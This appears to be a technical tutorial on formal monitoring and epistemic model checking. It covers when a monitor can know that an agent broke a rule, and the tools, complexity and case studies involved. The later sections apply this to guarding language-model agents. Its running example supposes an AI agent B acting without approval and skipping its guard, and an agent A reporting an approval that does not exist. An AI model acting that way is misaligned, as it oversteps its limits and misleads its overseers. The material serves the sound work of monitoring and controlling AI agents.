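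If every infinite path counts as a run, eventual detection implies detection by some deadline. Suppose the system has n states and a faulty run looks like a fault-free one for more than n² steps after the fault. There are only n² pairs of states, so the two runs must revisit a pair. They can then repeat that loop forever, and the monitor M never detects the fault. A claim that M will detect faults "eventually" but without a deadline therefore depends on an assumption, such as fairness, that rules out some infinite paths.

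### What M can find out about B

Suppose M sees B make the change but sees nothing about approvals. For every run in which B acts without approval, there is another in which B acts with approval and M sees the same things. M can therefore never know that B broke the rule, and is in the same position as the observer in System 2.

Now suppose a log records every approval before B can act on it, and M reads the log. If B makes the change and the log has no approval for it, M knows at once that B acted without approval.

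If entries can reach M up to D steps late, M has to wait D steps after an unapproved change before it knows the change was unapproved. If there is no limit on the delay, M never knows, even if every entry is certain to arrive eventually, because it can never rule out that an approval exists and its entry is still on the way. An unlimited delay was not a problem in System 4 because the evidence was an alert, which the observer recognises whenever it arrives. Here the evidence is a missing entry, and an entry only counts as missing once its deadline has passed.

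M also needs a way to detect that a deadline has passed. Bollig describes a system in which either a fault produces an event within the first second, or there is no fault and the first event comes after 100 seconds. One second of silence is therefore enough for the observer to rule out a fault. But a monitor that runs only when an event arrives will not react until the 100 seconds are over, so it needs a timer to react sooner.

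When time is measured as a continuous quantity, detection by a deadline remains decidable, but no algorithm can check opacity for every system, even if the observer sees exact time stamps. Designers who need to check opacity can avoid this problem by counting time in steps.

### Building the monitor

M generally can't tell which state the system is in, but it can keep track of all the states that fit its observations. Bollig's construction does this as follows:

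1. Begin with the set of all states in which the system might start.
2. After each observation, find every state that the system could have reached from a state in the current set by a step that looks like this to M. These states form the new set.
3. M knows a fact if it is true in every state in the set.

The running example has four states, since the change may or may not be approved and B may or may not have made it. The table follows a run in which the change has no approval. Any approval would appear in the log during the first step, before B can act.

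| Event | States possible for M without the log | States possible for M with the log |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Approved or unapproved; not made | Approved or unapproved; not made |
| A step with no log entry | Approved or unapproved; not made | Unapproved; not made |
| B makes the change | Approved or unapproved; made | Unapproved; made |

Without the log, two states are always possible for M, and B has broken the rule in only one of them. The log rules out the other state, so M knows that B has broken the rule.

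The state of the system doesn't always record enough about the past. Suppose B can undo the change, and the system then returns to the same state whether or not the change had approval. A monitor that tracked only states would lose the record of the violation. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, give a similar example and solve the problem by tracking pairs of a system state and the past information needed to evaluate the formula, such as whether a fault has occurred.

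The construction must also account for conditions on infinite runs. It first deletes every state from which no permitted run can continue, because an impossible future could otherwise leave M uncertain.

A system with n states has 2^n sets of states, so the monitor may need up to 2^n states of its own, which is 16 for n = 4 and about a billion for n = 30. Many of these sets may never arise; without the log, for example, M uses only two of the 16. M also doesn't need to store all the sets in advance, since it can calculate each new set from the previous one as observations come in.

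### True, false and unknown

M may also have to judge whether a whole run follows a rule, although it has only seen the beginning. Bollig's monitor gives one of three verdicts:

- *True*: M knows that the run satisfies the rule, whatever happens next.
- *False*: M knows that the run violates the rule, whatever happens next.
- *Unknown*: M knows neither.

The monitor produces these verdicts by running two of the machines just described, one for the rule and one for its negation. A verdict of true or false is final, because further observations can only rule out more runs.

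Suppose the rule is that B never makes the change without approval, and B can make it only once. With the log, M's verdict becomes true as soon as an approval entry appears, even before B acts, because B's one change would then be approved. If there is no entry, the verdict stays unknown until B makes the change, then becomes false. Without the log, the verdict stays unknown even after B acts.

These two kinds of "unknown" have different causes. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015) point out in *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* that if a monitor is uncertain because events are hidden from it, someone who could see the actual run could settle the question. More sensors or logs help only with this kind of uncertainty, because nobody can yet settle a question about the future.

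A rule is *monitorable* in a given system if, after every possible sequence of observations, some continuation would lead to a final verdict. The rule about B is monitorable with the log, because while the verdict is unknown, B may still act and settle it. Without the log it isn't, because once B has made the change, no later observation can produce a verdict. Bollig calls a sequence of observations after which no verdict is possible "ugly".

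Monitorability doesn't guarantee that M will reach a verdict. If no approval entry appears and B never makes the change, M never reaches one, even with the log. So monitorability can't replace a deadline when someone has to respond to a violation.

Monitorability concerns the possible continuations of every sequence of observations, so unlike diagnosability and opacity, it isn't a single formula that holds or fails in the system. An algorithm can still decide it by building the monitor and checking that every reachable state can lead to one with a final verdict. Bollig and his coauthors note that the exact complexity of this problem is an open question when time consists of steps.

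### The cost of nested knowledge

Suppose A should keep reporting a violation until A knows that M has detected it. The stopping condition is K_A K_M P e, which takes much more computation to check than K_M P e. To determine what A knows about M's knowledge, the checker has to track which sets of states M might currently consider possible.

For a system with 4 states, M has up to 16 sets. A must then consider up to 4 × 16 = 64 combinations of a system state and one of M's sets. The machine for A tracks sets of these combinations, so it may have up to 2^64 states, or about 2 × 10^19. With one more level, such as M knowing that A knows that M knows, the limit has more than 10^19 digits.

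Each change in a formula from one agent's knowledge to another's can add another exponential to the complexity. The complexity is therefore *non-elementary*, meaning that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds it for all formulas.

In July 2026, Bollig and colleagues published a logic that avoids this by forbidding one agent's knowledge operator inside another's. It still allows K_M inside K_M, which takes much less computation to handle. Whether M knows something depends only on M's observations, so the answer is the same in every run that M can't distinguish from the actual one. The machine for the inner formula can therefore run alongside the machine for the outer one.

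Checking formulas in this logic is EXPSPACE-complete, even with one agent and a single knowledge operator. It takes at most an exponential amount of memory, and some cases need that much. The restriction removes the growing stack of exponentials, but the general problem is still hard. An earlier logic with the same restriction needs only polynomial memory, but it lacks the past operators needed to express statements like "a fault has occurred".

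The new logic covers diagnosability, with or without a deadline, and opacity. For those formulas, a designer can still use the specialised methods, which take less computation. The new logic doesn't cover A's condition for stopping its reports, or the rule that A closes the request only if it knows that B knows p.

### Several monitors with partial views

Often no single monitor sees everything. Suppose B can write to two databases, and monitors M₁ and M₂ each see all approvals but only the changes to one of the databases. Neither can detect every violation, but one of them detects each violation. Bollig calls such a system *codiagnosable* within D steps:

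G(e → X^D(K_M₁ P e ∨ K_M₂ P e)).

Each monitor runs its own machine, and an alarm from either one counts. This adds no false alarms, because neither monitor raises an alarm unless it knows that a fault has occurred.

With a single monitor, detecting faults by a deadline also allowed M to confirm their absence. This is no longer true with several monitors. If B follows the rule, neither M₁ nor M₂ can rule out a violation in the other database, so neither can confirm that there was no fault, although together they would detect any fault.

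The reverse is also possible. Suppose an auditor sends a confirmation to one of the two monitors if there is no fault, and sends nothing if there is one. The monitor that gets the confirmation knows that there was no fault. After a fault, neither monitor gets a confirmation, but neither knows that there was a fault, because the confirmation might have gone to the other.

In that example, the monitors have distributed knowledge of the fault, since they could detect it by combining their observations. The same is true if M₁ reads only the approval log and M₂ sees only B's changes. After a violation, M₁ knows that there was no approval but not that B acted, while M₂ knows that B acted but not whether it had approval. Combining their alarms doesn't help, because neither monitor ever raises one. One of them has to forward its observations to the other, and the designer must include the forwarding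 delay in the deadline.

### Designing fault detectors for spacecraft

Bozzano and his coauthors used these ideas to design fault detectors for spacecraft. Their detectors read sensor data on board and raise alarms that start a recovery procedure. Discussions with engineers led them to three types of alarm:

| Alarm | It may be on only if a fault occurred | After a fault, it must come on |
|---|---|---|
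| Exact delay d | exactly d steps ago | exactly d steps later |
| Bounded delay d | within the last d steps | within d steps |
| Finite delay | at some time in the past | at some later time |

The middle column states *correctness*, which rules out false alarms, and the last column states *completeness*, which rules out missed faults. A third requirement, *maximality*, is that the alarm must be on whenever the detector knows the alarm's condition holds. For a finite-delay alarm, this is G(K P e → alarm). Without maximality, a detector could know about a fault and still wait before raising the alarm.

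Completeness is often unrealistic in practice. For example, nobody can tell that a light bulb has burnt out until someone tries to switch it on. Bozzano and colleagues therefore distinguish *system diagnosability*, which requires the detector to find out about the fault in every run, from *trace diagnosability*, which concerns a single run. A specification can then require an alarm only in runs where the detector can know about the fault.

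Their running example has two batteries, each with its own sensor, and the detector sees only whether the two sensor readings differ. If at most one fault can occur, a difference shows that a sensor is wrong, but not which one. A battery leak is also hard to detect. In one run, the detector sees a battery lose charge after a switch that should have taken it out of use. It can conclude that the battery is leaking only if it remembers that the battery was charged before the switch.

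The same distinction is useful for M. Suppose B can make changes through two interfaces, and M can see only one of them. M can detect every violation made through that interface, but not every violation overall. The designer should separate "M knows that no violation has occurred" from "M doesn't know whether one has", because the absence of an alarm could mean either. The detectors that Bozzano and his coauthors generate make this distinction.

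To generate a detector, they track sets of possible states, as in Bollig's construction, and label each set with the alarms it justifies. The aerospace company Thales Alenia Space tried the method on a case study based on the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter, a Mars probe. The model had 11 components, 10 faults and 90 bits of variables, which allow about 10^27 combinations of values. The resulting detector had only 754 states, and a model checker confirmed that it was correct. A second version of the case study, which included the timing of faults, produced a detector with 2,413 states.

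Most of the faults in the first case study were not system diagnosable, so no detector could have met a specification that required detection in every run. The engineers could generate a detector only because they were able to use a weaker specification.

### What M knows with a good model, a rough model or none

M's knowledge depends on both its observations and the model, because the model determines which runs M has to consider. Bollig distinguishes models that describe the system accurately, models that leave details open, and cases where there is no reliable model.

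A model that leaves details open usually contains runs that can't happen in reality. For example, if nobody knows how B chooses when to act, the model may let B act at any time. These extra runs can remove M's knowledge of faults but never add to it. So if M can detect every fault in the model, it can also detect every fault in the real system, provided that the model includes every real run.

Extra runs in the model can make a system appear opaque when it is not. M fails to learn a secret only because some run without the secret event looks the same to M. If that run exists only in the model, M could work out the secret in the real system. A rough model that is good enough for checking detection may therefore be unsuitable for checking secrecy.

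Assumptions have the opposite effect, because they remove runs. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (2022), Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez study monitors whose inputs are imprecise or missing. They find that stating assumptions about the system makes verdicts more precise, and they test the method on car emissions and heart-rate data. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) finds, in experiments with real-time systems, that assumptions can lead to earlier verdicts and allow a monitor to judge rules about events it can't observe.

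If the model also contains probabilities, a monitor can estimate the risk of a future fault, whereas diagnosis determines whether one has already happened. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes such a monitor for systems where it can observe faults when they occur but can't observe the full state.

Having no model means treating every sequence of events as possible. For each run with a hidden fault, there is then an otherwise identical run without it, so M can never know that a hidden fault has occurred. It can still judge rules about events it sees, but only some of them:

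| Rule | What M can establish without a model |
|---|---|
| B never makes a change without an earlier approval entry | A violation, as soon as it happens |
| A answers at least one request | Compliance, as soon as A answers |
| A answers every request within ten steps | A violation, once ten steps have passed without an answer |
| A answers every request sooner or later | Nothing |

The first and third rules are *safety* properties, meaning that every violation shows up after finitely many steps. The second is a *co-safety* property, meaning that compliance shows up after finitely many steps. Both kinds are monitorable if M sees all the relevant events. The last rule is not monitorable, because at any point A can still answer every open request later or leave a future request unanswered. Adding a deadline turns it into the third rule, which M can check.

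The first rule is about approval entries in the log, not the approvals themselves. Without a model, M can know that B made a change with no earlier approval entry in the log. To conclude that the change was not approved, M has to assume that the log is complete.

If such an assumption is false, M can "know" things that aren't true. Suppose the designer assumes that the database rejects every unapproved change. The model then contains no run with a violation, so M gives the verdict true before observing anything and never raises an alarm. A model for detecting faults must therefore include runs in which the faults occur, even if the designer believes that other safeguards prevent them.

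If M observes something that can't happen in any run of the model, the model is wrong, and M's set of possible states becomes empty. Like an agent with no possible world left, M would then conclude both that B broke the rule and that it didn't. M should instead report that the model doesn't fit. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) deals with physical systems such as cars, where every model deviates somewhat from reality. It presents a method for generating monitors that check during operation whether the model's assumptions still hold, together with a proof that the checks are correct even when sensors are imprecise.

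M cannot detect other errors from its observations alone. If the log loses an approval entry and B then makes the approved change, M sees exactly what it would see after a violation. It raises a false alarm and can discover the mistake only with information from outside the log, such as a copy of the approval from the reviewer.

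## Checking the specification with a model checker

The examples so far have been small enough to check by hand. But a protocol with a dozen messages, each of which can get lost, has 4,096 combinations of lost and delivered messages. A model checker takes a description of a system and a formula, and automatically decides whether the formula holds in every run. It checks the description, not the running agents, so a wrong list of observations or a missing run makes its result unreliable, as it would a proof by hand.

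### Choosing a tool

MCMAS, MCK and VerICS date from the 2000s and check formulas that combine time and knowledge. *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007) describes all three. SMCDEL handles dynamic epistemic logic, so it works with announcements and event models. *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles* (Miedema and Gattinger, 2023) explains how SMCDEL stores these. VITAMIN, a newer tool, checks what groups of agents can achieve. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check strategies proposed by a language model.

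| Tool | Input | Formulas about | Memory | Common knowledge | Signs of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS | Each agent's variables, actions and rules, in a language called ISPL | Time, knowledge, abilities of groups | Current local state | Yes | Standard of comparison in 2020 |
| MCK | A program for each agent and for the environment | Time, knowledge | Current observation, clock or perfect recall | Yes | Consensus study in 2025 |
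| SMCDEL | Variables, a law, and who observes what | Knowledge before and after messages | Perfect recall | Yes | Version 1.3.0 in 2024, more work in 2025 |
| VerICS | Networks of automata, with or without clocks | Time (including real time), knowledge | Current local state | Yes | Survey in 2007 |
| VITAMIN | States, joint actions and transitions | Abilities of groups | Strategies of limited size | Not in the logic Aruta and colleagues used | Strategy study in 2026 |

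MCK is the best fit when the specification depends on what agents remember. The author can check what B must know assuming B has only its current observation, then check what M must not learn assuming M has perfect recall. In MCMAS, the author has to add history variables to an agent's state to get the same effect. However, Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov proved in 1999 that, for agents with perfect recall, no algorithm can check every formula that contains both common knowledge and the operator "until".

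SMCDEL suits questions about particular messages, such as whether M can work out p after A writes to B. It has no operator for "always", so the user has to list each sequence of messages to check. VerICS can model delays in milliseconds, while MCK and MCMAS count time in steps.

*Petri Net Based Symbolic Model Checking for Computation Tree Logic of Knowledge* (He and Liu, 2020) describes MCMAS as the state of the art but ISPL as hard to read. An ISPL model also needs an extra agent, the environment, to connect all the others, which makes large models awkward to extend. Because these tools are old, especially VerICS, it's worth installing a tool and running one of its own examples before writing a model for it.

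### The lost message as an input file

The lost-message model takes only a few lines in SMCDEL:

```
-- 1: the change has approval
-- 2: A's message has reached B
VARS 1,2
LAW  (1 | (~ 2))
OBS  a: 1
     b: 2
VALID? ((~ 2) | (b knows that 1))
VALID? ((~ 1) | (a knows that (b knows that 1)))
WHERE? (2 & (~ (a knows that (b knows that 1))))
```

The symbols ~, | and & mean "not", "or" and "and". The two variables have four combinations of values, and the law excludes the one in which a message arrives without approval. The remaining three are the worlds w1 (approved, message arrived), w2 (approved, message lost) and w3 (not approved). Each agent's relation follows from the variables it observes, so nobody has to draw it. Two states look the same to an agent when those variables have the same values in both.

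The first query is whether B knows about the approval whenever the message has arrived, and the answer is yes. The second is whether A knows that B knows whenever the change has approval, and the answer is no. The last query lists the states in which the message arrived but A still doesn't know that B knows, and the only one is w1.

Unlike a counterexample to an ordinary rule, w1 shows nothing going wrong, since the change has approval and B has the message. Reading the formula from the outside in shows why it fails there. "A knows" fails in w1 because A cannot tell w1 from w2, where "B knows" fails. "B knows" fails in w2 because B cannot tell w2 from w3, where the change has no approval. The full explanation is the chain w1, w2, w3. A formula with more nested knowledge operators can need a longer chain.

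Suppose B looks up the approval in a copy that may be out of date, and the requirement is that B makes the change only if it knows p, that the change has approval. The model checker may report a run in which the change is approved and B makes it. This run violates the requirement because B cannot distinguish it from another run in which the copy is the same but someone has just withdrawn the approval. The author can find that second run by checking the simpler formula "if the copy shows approval, the change has approval" and reading its counterexample.

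VerICS can find both runs together using bounded model checking. This method describes all runs up to some length k as one large formula of ordinary logic, then passes it to a solver that looks for values that make it true. Lomuscio and Penczek explain that translating "B considers it possible that p is false" adds another run to the formula, one that reaches a state where p is false and B's local state is the same. A solution therefore contains both the run that breaks the requirement and the run that B can't rule out. If there is no solution, the author increases k and tries again.

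Once the author has both runs, they have to decide whether the one the agent can't rule out could really happen. If it couldn't, the model contains too many runs and needs another assumption. Otherwise, the agent needs more information or the requirement has to be weaker.

Al-Bataineh (2017), in *Epistemic Model Checking of Atomic Commitment Protocols with Byzantine faults*, used counterexamples to turn a knowledge-based program into an ordinary one. The protocol is two-phase commit, which databases use to make a change everywhere or nowhere. A coordinator collects votes from the participants and tells them to commit only if all vote yes. In this version the coordinator may cheat, and a participant should detect the cheating if it can. The user guesses an ordinary test for "I know that the coordinator is cheating", and MCK checks whether the test and the knowledge formula agree when the program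 uses them. If they don't, the user studies the counterexample, corrects the guess and runs MCK again.

A reasonable guess at the condition is "I voted no and the coordinator told me to commit", since a participant that voted no then has proof that the instruction is wrong. A participant that voted yes and is told to commit doesn't have this proof, because everyone else may have voted yes too. It needs extra evidence, which can come from the other participants' votes in the runs where Al-Bataineh's model lets participants see them.

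### How one diagram stands for many states

Listing states one by one soon becomes impossible, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Most of these tools therefore describe sets of states with formulas and store them as binary decision diagrams (BDDs).

In a small example, three variables describe each state: t (the tests have passed), p (the change has approval) and r (the message has arrived). A's message was lost in the states that satisfy p ∧ ¬r. A full decision tree for this formula has one node for t, two for p and four for r, each with a "yes" branch and a "no" branch. Each path ends in 1 if the state satisfies the formula and in 0 if it doesn't.

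The tree can be made smaller by merging identical parts and removing any node whose branches both lead to the same place. Here t makes no difference, so its node is removed, leaving only the nodes for p and r. The node for p leads to 0 if p is false and to the node for r if p is true. The node for r leads to 0 if r is true and to 1 if r is false. This diagram represents two states, one where the tests have passed and one where they haven't. With 20 more variables that make no difference, the diagram would still have two nodes, but it would represent 2²¹ states, or about two million.

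For a fixed order of the variables, each set of states has exactly one binary decision diagram (BDD). The operations "and", "or" and "not" work directly on the diagrams, without listing the states one by one. To check a rule, the tool computes the diagram for the reachable states that break it, and the rule holds if that diagram is just 0.

Knowledge takes one more operation. Agent i knows ψ if ψ is true for all values of the variables that i doesn't observe, as long as those values obey the law. Miedema and Gattinger write this as

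K_i ψ = ∀(variables i does not observe) (law → ψ),

where "∀x φ" means that φ is true both with x set to true and with x set to false. In the lost-message model the law is r → p, and B observes r but not p. "B knows p" is therefore ∀p((r → p) → p). With p true, the formula inside is true. With p false, it comes down to r. Both have to hold, so "B knows p" is equivalent to r: B knows about the approval exactly when the message has arrived.

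The result can go straight into the next calculation. A observes p but not r, so "A knows that B knows p" is ∀r((r → p) → r). The formula inside is false when r is false, so A never knows that B knows p. This agrees with the chain of three worlds, but the calculation reaches the answer without examining the worlds individually. For common knowledge, the tool repeats such a calculation until the set of states stops shrinking.

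Diagrams stay small only if the variables are in a good order. Suppose p₁ to pₙ record which of n requests are urgent, and pₙ₊₁ to p₂ₙ record which have approval. The formula "some urgent request has approval" is (p₁ ∧ pₙ₊₁) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ ∧ p₂ₙ). In this order, its BDD needs at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ nodes, or over two million for 20 requests, because it has to record which requests are urgent before it reaches the first approval variable. If the two variables for each request are next to each other, 2n + 2 nodes are enough, which is 42 for 20 requests.

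### What a compact model costs

*Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how hard model checking is in the worst case when the input is a compact description. Problems in P can be solved in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. PSPACE-complete problems, such as checking opacity, need only polynomial memory but may take exponential time.

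| The formula contains | Worlds listed one by one | BDDs | Mental programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge only | P | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Knowledge and public announcements | P | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Knowledge and any kind of event | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The results for listed worlds and BDDs hold for both knowledge and belief, while those for mental programs are for the more general logic that covers belief. Mental programs, an alternative to BDDs, describe an agent's relation with a short program that changes variables. For an agent that doesn't know whether p, the program could be "set p to true or false and leave the rest alone". Little software supports mental programs so far, although Behnke and colleagues plan to add support for them to SMCDEL.

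A compact description makes the simplest logic harder to check because complexity is measured relative to the size of the input. If the input lists every world, an algorithm can visit each one in time proportional to the length of the list. A description with 50 Boolean variables fits on a page, but it can describe 2⁵⁰ states, and the truth of a knowledge formula may depend on a large share of them.

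The proof of hardness uses the same link between knowledge and "for all" as the calculation with B. Deciding whether a quantified formula such as ∀x∃y(x ↔ y) is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Behnke and colleagues translate this problem into a question about knowledge by giving each quantifier an agent that observes every variable except the quantified one. Agent 1 doesn't observe x, so "agent 1 knows" means "for all x". Agent 2 doesn't observe y, so "agent 2 considers it possible" means "there is a y". The example becomes "agent 1 knows that agent 2 considers it possible that x and y are equal". Any quantified formula can be translated this way into a knowledge formula of similar length, so an algorithm that could always check knowledge formulas quickly would solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

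Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm can check the states one at a time and discard each one afterward. To handle announcements, it keeps a list of them and tests whether each state would remain after them. This saves memory but can take exponential time. SMCDEL instead updates a BDD after every announcement, which is usually much faster but can take exponential memory. Announcing the formula about urgent requests, for example, would take exponential memory.

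Model checking looks easier in the table when the worlds are listed only because the list itself may already be exponentially long. Behnke and colleagues therefore suggest writing a system directly in compact form instead of listing its worlds and then compressing the list.

### The dining cryptographers

Researchers have long compared these tools on a puzzle by the cryptographer David Chaum. Three cryptographers learn that someone has paid for their dinner, either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA). They want to find out whether the NSA paid, but if one of them paid, they don't want to reveal which one.

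Each pair of neighbouring cryptographers flips a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then says whether the two coins in view landed the same way or differently, and a cryptographer who has paid says the opposite. An odd number of "different" answers means a cryptographer paid, and an even number means the NSA did. This works because two people report on every coin, so the coins cancel out, and only a payer's reversed answer can make the total odd.

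The requirement combines knowledge with secrecy. Lomuscio and Penczek write it roughly as follows for each cryptographer i:

(odd ∧ ¬paid_i) → AX(K_i(another cryptographer paid) ∧ for each other k, ¬K_i paid_k),

where AX means "at the next step, whatever happens". If the count is odd and i didn't pay, i will know that one of the others did, but not which. Three review agents could use the same protocol to tell B that one of them objects to a change without revealing who, provided that at most one does.

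The puzzle works for any number of cryptographers, which makes it a convenient benchmark. By 2007, tools could handle eight or more, with about 10³⁶ states. A tool by He and Liu verified two formulas for 1,200 cryptographers, with about 10¹⁰⁸⁰ states, in under 14 hours on an ordinary PC. They modelled the protocol as a Petri net, a kind of flow diagram, and used its structure to choose a good order for the BDD variables. Their tool also computes transitions and agents' relations only when a formula needs them, whereas MCMAS builds them all first.

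Learning can make a model harder to store even though it removes possibilities. Miedema and Gattinger measured SMCDEL's diagrams for 13 cryptographers. The BDD grows from 29 nodes to 53,342 after 12 announcements, because each announcement links variables that were previously independent. They also tried zero-suppressed diagrams, which leave out variables that must be false instead of variables that make no difference. In this case the best variant used 49,156 nodes, about 8% fewer.

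### A consensus protocol that can stop earlier

Alpturer and colleagues used MCK to look for wasted time in published protocols, including FloodSet, the consensus protocol described earlier. If up to t agents can crash, FloodSet's textbook rule is to wait t + 1 rounds and then choose the lowest value seen.

A simultaneous decision requires common knowledge, so the researchers could state exactly when agents have enough information to decide. An agent can decide on a value v once it knows that, if it hasn't itself crashed, the agents still working have common knowledge that someone started with v. The researchers used MCK to check whether this condition first becomes true after t + 1 rounds, as the textbook rule suggests.

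With three agents and up to two crashes, the agents have the knowledge they need to decide safely after two rounds, not three. If an agent crashes in each of the two rounds, only one agent is left, so no disagreement is possible. If one of the rounds has no crash, all the survivors have the same values from then on.

The same argument works for n agents whenever the number of allowed crashes t is at least n − 1, so the researchers proposed the rule of t + 1 or n − 1 rounds, whichever is smaller. MCK confirmed the rule in every case it could finish checking, and the researchers then proved it for any number of agents.

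They then changed what the agents record. In one variant, each agent also counts the messages it received in the latest round, including its own. An agent with a count of 1 knows that all the others have crashed, so it can decide at once. A count of 2 gives no such advantage. Also remembering the previous count doesn't allow earlier simultaneous decisions, but it helps when agents may decide at different times.

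MCK can also construct the decision rule, which is called synthesis. The user writes the knowledge-based program with a blank in place of each knowledge test, and states which knowledge formula each blank must match. MCK then fills each blank with a test on the agent's own variables. For three agents and one possible crash, it filled in "false" for both decisions after the first round. After the second round, the agent decides on 0 if it has seen a 0, and otherwise on 1 if it has seen a 1. The agents' local states include a clock, which guarantees only one correct way to fill the blanks.

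The table shows running times on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory. The researchers stopped each run after ten minutes.

| Agents | Crashes allowed | FloodSet, checking | FloodSet, synthesis | With a message count, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 s | 1.0 s | 0.4 s |
| 4 | 4 | 3.3 s | 5 min 40 s | 28 s |
| 5 | 2 | 35 s | 2 min 42 s | over 10 min |
| 5 | 5 | 72 s | over 10 min | over 10 min |
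| 6 | 1 | 73 s | over 10 min | over 10 min |
| 6 | 2 | over 10 min | over 10 min | over 10 min |

A faster computer would move these limits only a little. In earlier tests, a few more cases finished within five hours, but many were still unfinished after as long as two days.

### Keeping the model small enough

According to Alpturer and colleagues, BDD methods can usually handle models with 100 to 200 Boolean variables. Ten agents with ten yes-or-no facts each require 100 variables. In the consensus protocols, every agent sends a message to every other agent, so six agents exchange 30 messages per round.

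Extra variables slow checking more than extra rounds do. When the agents also remembered their previous count, checking three agents took about four and a half minutes, whether the model ran for one round or four. A model of AI agents should therefore include only the variables it needs. The modeller usually has to reduce the text of a message to one or two facts, such as "this message reports an approval". However, a limit on the number of variables doesn't translate directly into a limit on states. With six consensus agents and up to two crashes, MCK didn't finish within ten minutes, while the regular structure of the dining cryptographers allowed a specialised tool to check 1,200 diners.

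Checking can handle larger cases than synthesis can, so the researchers recommend using synthesis on the smallest cases to suggest a general rule, then checking that rule on somewhat larger ones. Neither method covers all sizes, so the last step is a proof by hand. The new FloodSet rule went through all three steps. For an agent protocol, the author could synthesize B's test for two agents and one lost message, check it for four agents, and then prove that it remains correct as more agents are added.

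Avoiding knowledge operators where they add nothing also helps. Bounded model checking could not handle the researchers' common-knowledge condition, but it checked the ordinary requirements, such as agreement, in 2 minutes 5 seconds for a complicated protocol with five agents and up to four crashes. When they included the knowledge condition and used BDDs, checking the same protocol took over ten minutes with three agents.

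By Moses's principle, if B is deterministic, "B makes the change only if it has approval" holds exactly when "B makes the change only if it *knows* that it has approval" holds. The author can therefore check the first statement, which doesn't use K, with the faster method. Checking secrecy, nested knowledge and the earliest safe moment to act still requires an epistemic model checker.

### What agents can bring about

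So far the agents' programs have been part of the model. A designer who doesn't have a program yet may want to know whether a suitable one exists. For example, can A and B make sure that B learns of the approval and M doesn't, whatever the other agents do? Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses such questions with formulas like ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩φ, which means that A and B have strategies that together ensure φ. Strategy logic also gives strategies names, so a formula can express, for instance, that two agents use the same one.

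An agent's limited information restricts which strategies it can follow, because it has to act the same way in situations it can't distinguish. For example, B can't follow the strategy "make the change if it has approval" when it can't tell whether it has approval.

Even then, "B can do it" has two meanings. Suppose the database needs one of two scripts, depending on its version, and B doesn't know the version. B can succeed in what logicians call the objective sense, because one of the scripts will work, even though B doesn't know which. In the subjective sense, one strategy has to work in every situation that B considers possible, so B can't succeed until it learns the version. A designer who wants B to succeed without relying on luck needs the subjective reading.

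*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how hard these questions are when each choice depends only on the agent's current observation. Compact descriptions again make checking harder. An agent that observes ten yes-or-no variables can have 1,024 different observations, so with two possible actions it has 2¹⁰²⁴ strategies. Checking ATL on a compact model is complete for P^NEXP, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can call a procedure that searches for exponentially large objects, such as whole strategies. An earlier paper had placed the problem in a class believed to be smaller.

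The two readings also differ in computational complexity. For questions about a single step on compact models, the objective reading is PSPACE-complete, while the subjective one is as hard as full ATL. Strategy logic with knowledge is PSPACE-complete when the input lists all states, but its complexity rises to a much larger class, AEXP(poly), when the input is compact. These are worst-case results, but those for compact models apply to the kind of input that MCMAS and MCK read.

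If agents have perfect recall and different information, no algorithm can answer every such question. Catalin Dima and Ferucio Țiplea published a proof for ATL in 2011. What A should do may depend on what B has seen, on what B can infer about A's observations, and so on, with no limit as the history grows. In some systems, agents can succeed only by jointly writing out the steps of a program that never stops. As with epistemic planning, an algorithm that answered every such question could therefore also determine whether any program halts, which is impossible.

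The problem is solvable for a single agent, because an algorithm can track the set of states that the agent considers possible, as Bollig's monitors do. It is also solvable for a group whose members share all their observations, since the group then acts like a single agent. If A and B must keep some information to themselves, the designer can keep the problem solvable by limiting their memory or the length of the protocol.

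Allowing only simple strategies also makes the search manageable. Aruta and colleagues consider strategies that are ordered lists of rules, such as "if the request is urgent, ask the reviewer; otherwise wait", with a limit on their total length. There are still exponentially many, but checking one is much easier than finding one that works, so they had the language model Qwen3-32B propose strategies and VITAMIN check them. On a new collection of test problems, with up to 50 states and groups of up to 11 agents, the combination reached the correct outcome in 92% of cases. The system accepts a strategy only if it passes the check, so a bad proposal can't lead to a false guarantee, but failure to find a strategy doesn't prove that none exists. The logic also has no knowledge operators, so it can't yet express the question about B and M.

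## Connecting the checked model to running AI agents

A model checker's result applies to running agents only if they behave as the checked model describes, and nothing in that description makes a language model do so. Suppose the checker has confirmed that B makes the change only if it knows that the change has been approved (p). If B's language model then calls the database without waiting for A's message, the result no longer applies. There are four main ways to close this gap between the description and the agents' behavior.

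| Approach | What it guarantees | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Guard on actions | An action runs only if its knowledge condition holds in the guard's record | An accurate record, and no way around the guard |
| Runtime check on messages | Messages follow stated rules, or claims rest on other claims that still stand | Rules and recorded links that cover what matters |
| Translation into a formal model | The checker's answer is correct for the formal model | A correct translation by a language model |
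| Verification of the network | The trained network satisfies the formula in a modelled environment | A small network and an accurate model of the environment |

### Guards that control actions

With a guard in place, the language model can only propose actions, and an ordinary program decides whether to carry them out. This also simplifies the checking beforehand, because the author can cover whatever B's language model might do by describing it as a component that may propose anything at any time. A's messages need a guard too, because if A's language model could report an approval that doesn't exist, B wouldn't know p even after receiving the report.

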